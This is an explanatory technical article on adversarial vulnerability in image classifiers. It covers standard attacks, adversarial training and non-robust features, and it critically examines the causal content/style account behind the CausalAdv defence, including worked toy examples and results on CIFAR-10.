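# Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability: content, style and non-causal features

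## Background: adversarial examples, predictive features and causal graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image classification, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a horse looks unchanged, but the network labels it a truck. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and it persists. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judge neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

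Causal explanations of adversarial vulnerability divide the hidden causes of an image into content, which is causally tied to the label, and style, which is at most correlated with it. On this view, networks fail because they rely on style. A rival explanation uses only correlations, in which networks learn patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

### Attacks and adversarial training

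An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ has 3,072 entries, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each image has one of ten labels, such as cat, ship or truck. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small. The loss grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label $y$.

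An attacker runs the same machinery backwards. The parameters now stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to add to the image that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry of $x$, so the permitted images fill a small box around the original, called a ball of radius $\epsilon$ under this measure of distance. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files normally store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels. Some papers bound the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, and results under the two limits are not comparable.

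*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of why such a small change matters, using the simplest case, a linear model that scores an image by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. If the attacker moves every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the shift is about $96m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and with weights of equal size it would typically shift the score by less than $2m$. The attack raised the error of a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% (at $\epsilon = 0.25$, a generous limit that suits nearly black-and-white digits). This explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one,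 but not why a trained network puts weight on such fragile directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this idea. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then takes one step that moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the box after each one. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs two versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, with no settings to tune, and scores the defence by the worst case over all four.

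The standard defence is adversarial training, training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that images and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. The inner maximisation is the attack described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on attacked images instead of clean ones. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the parameters using the perturbed images. TRADES, a widely used variant, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions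 on an image and on its perturbed copy. A weight sets the balance between the loss and the penalty.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this matters less than one would fear. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final loss was nearly always the same. They therefore conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

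### Robust accuracy and the current best score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the current ones miss. This is a well-known problem with defences that make gradients uninformative, where PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

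An ordinary network has very low accuracy under attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard WideResNet-28-10, a common image architecture, which classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their own strongest attacks. The best figure now comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit and found that the most robust one has **75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy**. It is an adversarially trained network with an added step, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in its internal features. The 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the record is not recent. On average they have 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% clean accuracy,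 while the best classifier without any defence has 99.5% clean accuracy.

The 75% figure is therefore the one to compare with any defence tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, causal or not, with two cautions. The first is that scores depend on the attack used. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that scores under their PGD attack are about one point higher than AutoAttack scores, but they were working with adversarially trained networks, and the gap could be larger for other kinds of defence.

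The ceiling on accuracy under attack is also probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic images to 74%, then a record, and fitted curves to predict how accuracy would improve with more data and larger models. The curves flatten near 90%. After showing people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack also levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small and its images came from attacks on a single network, so the figure is rough, but it means that a perturbation within the allowed limits can sometimes change what a picture shows. They estimated that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is infeasible.

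### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The linear argument leaves open why models learn the fragile directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these directions are worth learning because they predict the label on both the training set and new images.

They make this precise for a two-class problem with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. "How furry is this image?" could be one, and so could some faint texture statistic without a name in any language. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

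$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

In words, the feature correlates with the label: on average it comes out positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted perturbations of $x$ and "inf" means the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attacker now does the worst to each image separately, and the feature must still point the right way on average. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

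A linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. The attacker can lower its average usefulness, $\rho$, by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. (This ignores the restriction of pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.) A feature that concentrates its weight on a few high-contrast entries may still be useful after this reduction, while one that combines a faint signal from thousands of entries may not, even if it predicts the label just as well. Ordinary training rewards only $\rho$, so it does not favor the first kind.

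The definitions alone do not show that real photographs contain such features. For that Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment which is still the main exhibit in this debate:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Write "cat" on it as its label, and do the same for the rest of the training set.
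4. Train a fresh network, in the ordinary way, on these apparently mislabelled images only.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, they chose it based on the original class, so all dog images might be labelled "cat". They also repeated the experiments on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs.

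| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The 43.7% result is lower but more informative. With random targets, the perturbation may add a little robust information about the target class, and a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this can account for a small part of the accuracy. It can't explain the result with fixed targets, because everything visible about the dog now goes with the label "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. What the network learned to reach 43.7% must have come from the perturbations, and it also worked on unperturbed photographs.

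In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on those images produced a network with substantial robustness. The same procedure produced almost no robustness when the features came from a standard network. They also found that architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network, which fits the idea that different networks learn the same fragile features.

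The paper itself notes two limits. First, an adversarial example does not have to exploit non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a network trained on those learns nothing that generalises. Second, the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is broader than the intuitive one, because it also includes certain combinations of a robust feature with a useless one.

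### Seeing and intervening

Every quantity in those definitions is an average over one fixed distribution of images, so the definitions don't capture why a feature correlates with a label. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. The stork count is a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but changing the stork population would not change the birth rate.

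A structural causal model is a way of writing down the missing information. It has one equation per variable,

$$V_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

which computes the variable $V_i$ from its direct causes $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (its "parents") and a noise term $U_i$ for everything else. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph. An everyday model might have rain depend on noise alone, open umbrellas depend on rain and on how forgetful people are, and wet pavements depend on rain and on street cleaning.

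The *do-operator*, a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from intervening to give it that value. $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{umbrellas open})$ is high because open umbrellas are good evidence of rain. $P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{umbrellas open}))$ is the ordinary chance of rain, because making people open their umbrellas does not affect the weather. To compute the second quantity, one replaces the equation for umbrellas with the fixed value "open" and leaves the other equations unchanged.

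A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value, so its causes no longer affect it. For example, if a stadium bans umbrellas, they stay shut whatever the weather. A *soft intervention* changes the mechanism, but the variable still depends on its causes. For example, if a shop hands out free umbrellas, people start opening them in lighter rain.

Two patterns in a causal graph matter especially for accounts of adversarial examples. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate. For example, rain brings out umbrellas and wets the pavement, so umbrellas and wet pavement occur together though neither causes the other. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, which makes them correlate only once its value is known. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated in general, but if a car won't start and its battery is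 fine, the tank is probably empty.

An image classifier learns $P(y \mid x)$, an observational quantity, and Schölkopf and colleagues stress that such predictions hold only while the conditions that produced the data stay the same. A network trained on photographs of cows standing on grass may well miss a cow on a beach. Causal accounts treat an attacker as someone who also changes the conditions, but at the scale of pixels. Causal models are harder to obtain than statistical ones, which need only passive observations, because learning causal relations often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene.

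The causal accounts differ in where they draw the arrows in their graphs. Yonggang Zhang, Mingming Gong and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the correlation between an image's style and its label. Kaihua Tang and colleagues attribute it to confounding, which they aim to remove by intervention. Niki Kilbertus, Giambattista Parascandolo and Bernhard Schölkopf focus on anticausal prediction, which infers a cause, such as the digit someone meant to write, from its effect, the image. Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li add the attacker's manipulation to the graph as a separate cause. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, explain adversarial vulnerability without a causal graph.

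## A causal graph of images with content and style

In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) drew a causal graph of how an attacked image is produced, and used it to trace adversarial vulnerability to a link between an image's style and its label. They published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2022, and named the defence they built on it CausalAdv. They drew the arrows from general knowledge about images, because methods that infer a graph from data are hard to apply to inputs with thousands of dimensions. Their argument about vulnerability therefore depends on the assumptions that make up the graph.

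### The variables and the arrows

The graph has seven variables:

- $C$, the content: the hidden causes of the image that matter for the task.
- $S$, the style: all the other hidden causes.
- $\tilde X$, the natural image.
- $Y$, the label.
- $\theta$, the parameters of the network under attack.
- $E$, the perturbation.
- $X$, the image the network receives, which is $\tilde X + E$.

Content and style both cause the natural image ($C \to \tilde X \leftarrow S$), but only content causes the label ($C \to Y$). In a photograph of a horse, the animal's shape would belong to $C$ and the lighting to $S$.

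Zhang and colleagues also assume that $S$ and $C$ are statistically independent. They describe style as "content-independent" and write this as $S \perp C$, but sorting the causes of an image into content and style doesn't make the two statistically independent. Grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow, so it counts as style, yet photographs of cows contain grass more often than photographs of ships do.

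The perturbation $E$ has three causes: the image $\tilde X$, the label to steer away from, and the parameters $\theta$ of the network under attack. This describes an attacker who can see all three. Removing the arrow from $\theta$ to $E$ gives a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the network's parameters. Removing the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $E$ gives a universal attack, in which one perturbation has to work on every image.

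### Two interventions on the perturbation

In the structural causal model, the equation for the perturbation is

$$E := M(\tilde X, Y, \theta, U_E)$$

where $M$ is the mechanism that produces it and $U_E$ is leftover randomness, such as the random starting point of a PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues define two distributions over images and labels by intervening on this one equation.

The hard intervention $do(E=0)$ fixes the perturbation at zero. The result is the natural distribution $P(X,Y)$, the ordinary photographs with their labels.

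The soft intervention replaces $M$ with a mechanism $M_{adv}$ that picks the worst permitted perturbation:

$$E_{adv} = \arg\max_{E \in \mathcal{B}} \; \ell\big(h(\tilde X + E;\theta),\, Y\big)$$

Here $h$ is the network, $\ell$ is the attacker's objective and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The intervention is soft because $E$ still depends on the image, the label and the parameters. It produces the *adversarial distribution* $P_\theta(X,Y)$, which has a subscript because each network has its own, and it shifts as the network trains. If the attacker's objective is the training loss, the network's average loss under $P_\theta$ is the quantity that Mądry and colleagues minimise in adversarial training. The definition describes the familiar adversarial attack as a change to a single mechanism.

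No arrow runs from $E$ to $C$, $S$ or $Y$, so neither intervention changes their values or their joint distribution.

### Where the two distributions differ

To find out what the attack does change, Zhang and colleagues split each distribution over styles:

$$P(X,Y) = \sum_{s} P(Y,s \mid X)\,P(X), \qquad P_\theta(X,Y) = \sum_{s} P_\theta(Y,s \mid X)\,P_\theta(X)$$

Dividing by the probability of the image, and separating label from style, gives the version that matters for a classifier:

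$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid X, s)\,P(s \mid X)$$

Adversarial perturbations are too faint to see, so the authors assume that they hardly change the distribution of images, $P_\theta(X) \approx P(X)$. The difference between the adversarial and natural distributions must then lie in $P(Y,s \mid X)$, the joint distribution of label and style given the image. They conclude that an attacker can change a network's decisions by changing only this association, without altering the content, and that fitting the natural association makes a network vulnerable.

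The approximation is weaker than it looks. An attack moves each image only a short distance, but it can move the image into a region where natural images almost never occur. An appendix to the paper mentions a method that detects adversarial examples with a two-sample test, which checks whether two datasets come from the same distribution. If such a test works, the two distributions of images differ measurably. In regions where natural images almost never occur, $P(Y,s \mid X)$ is also barely defined for the natural distribution, so there is little to compare.

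### What the attack leaves unchanged

According to the ICLR version, such a small perturbation hardly changes the style variables themselves, but the attack changes the association between $Y$ and $S$ given the image. This is consistent with the graph, where $S$ has no incoming arrows, so an intervention on $E$ cannot affect it. Summaries of this account often misreport the claim as the attacker changing the style of the image.

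Some of the confusion comes from Zhang and colleagues' wording. The introduction to the 2021 version states that attacks "just modify these nuisance factors", on the grounds that changing anything relevant to the task would fool people too. A later step in the same version treats style as something the attacker may change. The 2021 abstract describes the label as spuriously correlated with style "when an instance is given", meaning once the image is known, but the 2022 abstract omits that condition and calls the origin of adversarial vulnerability "the focus of models on spurious correlations".

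The condition matters because the natural image $\tilde X$ is a collider, a common effect of content and style. The only path from style to label in the natural image's part of the graph is $S \to \tilde X \leftarrow C \to Y$, and the collider blocks it unless we condition on $\tilde X$. Conditioning on the perturbed image $X$ also opens the path, because $X$ is an effect of $\tilde X$.

### An example with two coins

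Let $C$ and $S$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. With no attacker yet, the image is the single number $X = C + S$, and the label is $Y = C$.

Style carries no information about the label if you have not seen the image. When $S = 0$, the content coin is still fair, so $P(Y=1 \mid S=0) = 1/2$. The same holds for $S = 1$.

Now suppose you see that $X = 1$. One coin landed on 1 and the other on 0, but you can't tell which, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1/2$. If you then learn that $S = 0$, the 1 must have come from the content coin, and $P(Y=1 \mid X=1, S=0) = 1$. Had the style been 1, the probability would be 0. So once the image is known, style and label go from unrelated to perfectly correlated. The decomposition over styles gives the same answer for this image:

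$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The best classifier that uses only $X$ is right 75% of the time. It is always right when $X$ is 0 or 2, and right half the time when $X$ is 1. A classifier that uses only $S$ is right 50% of the time. One that uses both is always right, because it can recover the content by subtracting the style from the image, $C = X - S$.

However, an ordinary network doesn't get $S$ as a separate input. It computes any information about style from the image, so that information adds nothing to what the image already provides. The correlation can matter to a network only if the image contains some trace of the style.

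### How a fragile correction makes a network vulnerable

Suppose the image also has a second pixel that records the style faintly, with a value of 0.01 when $S=1$ and 0 when $S=0$. A network can now recover the content exactly by subtracting 100 times the second pixel from the first, so it scores 100% on natural images. Suppose also that an attacker may change the second pixel by up to 0.01, as long as it stays between 0 and 0.01.

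| Content | Style | Label | Natural image | Attacked image | Network's answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, correct |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0.01) | (2, 0.01) | 1, correct |

Accuracy falls to 50%. A network that did not use the second pixel would score 75% with or without the attack, so it would be more robust but less accurate on clean inputs.

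This is the most charitable reading of the account, and the central claim holds under it. Content and style are independent, and the attacker changes neither. The attack swaps two equally common kinds of image, so $P_\theta(X) = P(X)$ exactly. Only the association between image, style and label changes. The image (1, 0) always occurs with style 0 and label 1 under the natural distribution, and with style 1 and label 0 under the adversarial distribution.

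The example also shows a weak step in the derivation. Zhang and colleagues factor $P_\theta(Y,s \mid X)$ into $P_\theta(Y \mid X,s)$ and $P_\theta(s \mid X)$, and argue that a defence needs to align only the first factor with its natural counterpart, since the second may change. In the two-pixel world, the rule "label equals first pixel minus style" holds before and after the attack. The attacker changed only which style goes with the image, and this reversed the label. An attack can therefore succeed through the second factor alone. This doesn't invalidate their defence, because its objective has a separate term for $P(Y \mid X)$ as a whole.

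Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a small experiment for *CausalDiff*, a later defence from a different group. They generated 2,000 artificial data points from a graph of the same shape by drawing two random vectors separately, computing the label from one of them alone, and mixing both into the input with a random matrix. An ordinary classifier trained on these data had the highest clean accuracy of the four models they compared, but its accuracy under a PGD attack fell to 0% at $\epsilon = 1.2$. A model with separate variables for the two causes kept at least 71.8% accuracy at $\epsilon = 6.4$. (The data are not images, so these limits aren't comparable to 8/255.) The style vector, which didn't cause the label, was independent of it by construction, apart from chance correlations in a small sample. So an ordinary classifier can be highly vulnerable even when style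 on its own doesn't predict the label.

### Style alone cannot predict the label

The authors go one step further. They write that a model can fit the association between $Y$ and $S$ and so predict the label without using any content information, and they cite the relabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as consistent with this. In their own graph that is impossible. For any style $s$ and label $y$,

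$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c \mid s) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c) = P(y)$$

The first step uses the fact that only content causes the label, and the second uses the independence of $S$ and $C$. Knowing the style does not change the probability of any label, so a predictor that uses only style cannot do better than guessing. The networks trained on relabelled images did far better than guessing.

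Conditioning on the image does not help either, as a rerun of the relabelling experiment in the two-pixel world shows. If we attack the images whose first pixel is 1 and label each one with the network's wrong answer, the image (1, 0.01) gets the label 0 and the image (1, 0) gets the label 1, which are their natural labels. A new network could fit this training set perfectly with the rule "label 1 if the second pixel is 0", which uses only style. On natural images, this rule is right whenever the first pixel is 1 and wrong whenever it is 0 or 2, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. A network that combined the two pixels correctly would classify every natural image correctly, but it would do so by recovering the content.

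The same argument applies to any feature of a natural image. If style and content are independent, a feature that predicts the label must carry some information about content. The relabelled-data experiment succeeded, so either style and content are dependent in real photographs, or the fragile patterns that networks learn are faint traces of content rather than style.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to an answer in an appendix that compares their account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. They write that Ilyas and colleagues found some features to be useful but not robust, and that their own work explains why. In their explanation, labels correlate with the style variables given the image, so a network can predict labels by fitting that correlation, and "the style variables can be viewed as 'features'". They add that vulnerability is a failure of the network to extract content, and not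 merely a "human phenomenon", a mismatch between the features that people and networks notice. But Ilyas and colleagues' test for a useful feature averages over all images instead of holding the image fixed. An independent style variable has an average of zero and fails this test, so the appendix restates the correlation given the image without explaining how such a variable could be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

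Their implementation fits the account better than their wording does. The auxiliary network that models the association between style and label takes both the image and a style representation as input. The spread of that representation also depends on the label, which the authors justify by saying that style can predict the label, although in the graph it can't.

### Graphs that let style and content depend on each other

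Other researchers draw nearly the same graph with an extra hidden variable. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a "style and content decomposition" in which both $S$ and $C$ produce the image and only $C$ produces the label. It attributes the associations often observed between style and content to an unobserved confounder $U$ ($S \leftarrow U \to C$), though the text accompanying the definition also lists the absence of hidden confounders as a requirement. The survey's example is a commercial image classifier that missed a cow on a beach and gave "water" and "seashore" among its top five labels.

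This change is enough to repair the claim about style. If a common cause makes the style coin match the content coin nine times out of ten, a predictor that reads only style is right 90% of the time, without being given the image. Its accuracy drops to 50% if someone intervenes to set the style with a fresh coin, and to 10% if they make style and content disagree nine times out of ten. Style is now a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

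It also matters which variables the common cause affects. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) has it affect style and content, as the survey does. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) has it affect style and the label directly, $S \leftarrow L \to Y$. If the common cause affects style and content, style would not improve the predictions of a network that recovered the content perfectly. If it affects the label directly, style would still improve them, so ordinary training would reward using style no matter how well the network captured content.

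There is reasonable evidence that the dependence exists for backgrounds. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, took 50 images from each ImageNet class, removed the backgrounds with a segmentation model and measured the change in accuracy. Many classes lost accuracy, so the background had been helping, while some object-centred classes lost little or gained. Part of the loss may come from the images looking odd without backgrounds, but that would not explain why the effect differs so much between classes.

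The assumption that content and style are independent is still popular. *Harnessing Out-Of-Distribution Examples via Augmenting Content and Style* (2022) assumes that $P(C,S) = P(C)P(S)$, but acknowledges that spurious correlations appear frequently in data from outside the training distribution. *CausalDiff* trains its two hidden variables to share as little information as possible. It treats the adversarial perturbation as part of the variable that doesn't cause the label, an interpretation that the published CausalAdv account avoids.

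For adversarial examples, though, the evidence from backgrounds is indirect. A person can see a meadow and say that it isn't part of the cow, but can't see the patterns that the network learned from in the relabelled-data experiment. A common cause is also only one possible reason that those patterns correlate with the label. A faint fur texture in a photograph of a dog is there because the animal is a dog, so in the graph it is an effect of content on the pixels, with no need for a confounder. Both explanations predict that a network trained on such patterns will do well on ordinary photographs. Separating them would require an intervention that changes the content of an image while holding the suspected common cause fixed.

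## Training methods that align distributions or suppress style

CausalAdv, the defence that Zhang, Gong and colleagues built on their causal graph, trains a network so that the relationship between style and label is the same on adversarial images as on natural ones. Other methods try to stop style from influencing the prediction at all. Datasets don't label style, so both approaches have to estimate it, and both depend heavily on where that estimate comes from.

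### From two distributions to a training loss

CausalAdv starts from two gaps between the natural distribution $P$ and the adversarial distribution $P_\theta$. One is the gap in the label given the image, and the other is the gap in the label given both image and style. The objective adds them up:

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P_\theta(Y \mid X)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y \mid X,s),\, P_\theta(Y \mid X,s)\big)$$

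Here $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are, $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over styles and $\lambda$ is a weight. There is no formula for $P_\theta$, so Zhang and colleagues relax each gap into something a network can train on:

1. Let $Q_\theta(Y \mid X)$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. At any given input, the distance from $P$ to $P_\theta$ is at most the distance from $P$ to $Q_\theta$ plus the distance from $Q_\theta$ to $P_\theta$. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event.
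2. Pinsker's inequality bounds each distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The authors then replace $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ with KL itself.
3. Minimising the KL divergence from the labels to the network's output amounts to minimising cross-entropy (CE), the usual training loss for classifiers.

The first gap then becomes

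$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X + E_{adv};\theta), Y) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X;\theta), Y)\big]$$

which is training on attacked images plus, with weight $\gamma$, training on clean ones. The second gap gives the same pair of terms for an auxiliary classifier $g$, which predicts the label from a combined representation of image and style, $s(X)$.

The relaxation is only approximate. The bound in step 1 holds at a single input, but the loss averages one distance over natural images and the other over attacked ones, so the argument again needs $P_\theta(X) \approx P(X)$. The replacement in step 2 also breaks the bound whenever KL is below 0.5. For example, if KL is 0.02, Pinsker's bound is 0.1, five times as large. Zhang and colleagues argue that the replacement makes little difference, and they trained both versions to check. Keeping the square root lowered one variant's robust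 accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) from 54.44% to 52.98%, which removed more than half of its advantage over standard adversarial training, but slightly raised its accuracy under another attack.

### Style as what the classifier leaves unused

An image could have infinitely many styles, so Zhang and colleagues assume that $s(X)$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(X)$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If $g$ is linear, with a weight vector $W_j$ for each class $j$, Jensen's inequality bounds the average loss over all styles:

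$$\mathbb{E}_s\, \mathrm{CE}(g(s), y) \;\le\; \log \sum_j \exp\Big((W_j - W_y)^\top \mu(X) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_j - W_y\|^2\Big)$$

Training therefore needs only the mean and a chosen $\sigma$. The last term raises the score of every wrong class, so $g$ must score the right class higher than the others by a margin.

The mean comes from the network itself. An image classifier turns an image into a vector $r(X)$, its representation, and a final linear layer, the head, multiplies this by weights $W_c$ to get a score for each class. CausalAdv takes the scores $W_c\, r(X)$ as its estimate of content. Its estimate of the mean style is $W_s\, r(X)$, with $W_s$ chosen so that

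$$W_s M W_c^\top = 0$$

where $M$ is the covariance matrix of $r$. This makes the two estimates uncorrelated. If $r$ is normally distributed, they are also independent, as $C$ and $S$ are in the causal graph.

This method therefore defines style as whatever the head does not use, rather than discovering it as a cause in the data. A standard ResNet-18 represents an image by 512 numbers, and ten classes need ten weight vectors, so at least 502 independent directions count as style. The shape of an animal's ears would count as style if the head ignored it, while the grass in the background would count as content if the head relied on it.

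The method identifies the style correctly only if the network has already identified the content, as the two-pixel world from the previous section shows. The first pixel is $C+S$ and the second is $0.01\,S$. Suppose the representation is simply the two pixels. If the head has learned to subtract 100 times the second pixel from the first, its output is $C$ and the uncorrelated remainder is proportional to $S$. But if the head reads only the first pixel, its output is $C+S$ and the remainder is proportional to $S-C$. The method then treats this remainder as style, even though it predicts the label 75% of the time, just as well as the head does. The remainder and the head's output aren't independent either, since $S-C$ is odd exactly when $C+S$ is.

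### What the style terms reward

Putting the pieces together gives the loss that CausalAdv minimises:

$$\min_{\theta, W_g} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X + E_{adv}), Y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X), Y) + \lambda\big(\mathrm{CE}(\bar g(\mu(\tilde X + E_{adv})), Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\bar g(\mu(\tilde X)), Y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the auxiliary classifier with the margin built in. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains, and this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also drops out if $\lambda = 0$ and the network's own prediction on the clean image replaces the label in the first term. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that their method shares the spirit of both. It also means that the style terms are the only new ingredient. CausalAdv-M adds them to standard adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T adds them to TRADES.

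The style terms train $g$ to predict the label from the style estimate, on both natural and attacked images, rather than removing style. Because $g$ shares its representation with the main classifier, this pushes the network to encode information about the label in directions that the head does not use. In the causal graph, style cannot predict the label of a natural image, so with a perfect estimate of style, $g$ would stay at chance on natural images and learn nothing useful from them. The natural-image term can therefore help only to the extent that the style estimate contains some content.

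The attacker picks the perturbation knowing the label, so $g$ has another way to succeed on attacked images. In the two-pixel world, the second pixel of an attacked image is 0.01 exactly when the label is 1. A style classifier could predict the label from the perturbation without learning anything about the picture.

### The gains over adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy at the training checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

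| Network and attack | Training method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Standard adversarial training | 51.92% | 83.56% |
| | CausalAdv-M | 54.44% | 80.42% |
| | TRADES | 53.64% | 81.39% |
| | CausalAdv-T | 54.55% | 81.22% |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | Standard adversarial training | 49.58% | 86.63% |
| | CausalAdv-M | 51.56% | 85.24% |
| | TRADES | 52.46% | 84.32% |
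| | CausalAdv-T | 54.09% | 84.19% |

CausalAdv's best robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 54.09%, was slightly above the 53.74% of the strongest rival in the comparison, but it is about 21 points below today's record. On ResNet-18, CausalAdv-M gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy. CausalAdv-T gained less robust accuracy but lost almost no clean accuracy.

The style terms helped more when training ran longer. Standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Its PGD-20 accuracy on ResNet-18 dropped from 51.92% at the best checkpoint to 46.38% at the last, while CausalAdv-M's dropped from 54.44% to 51.82%.

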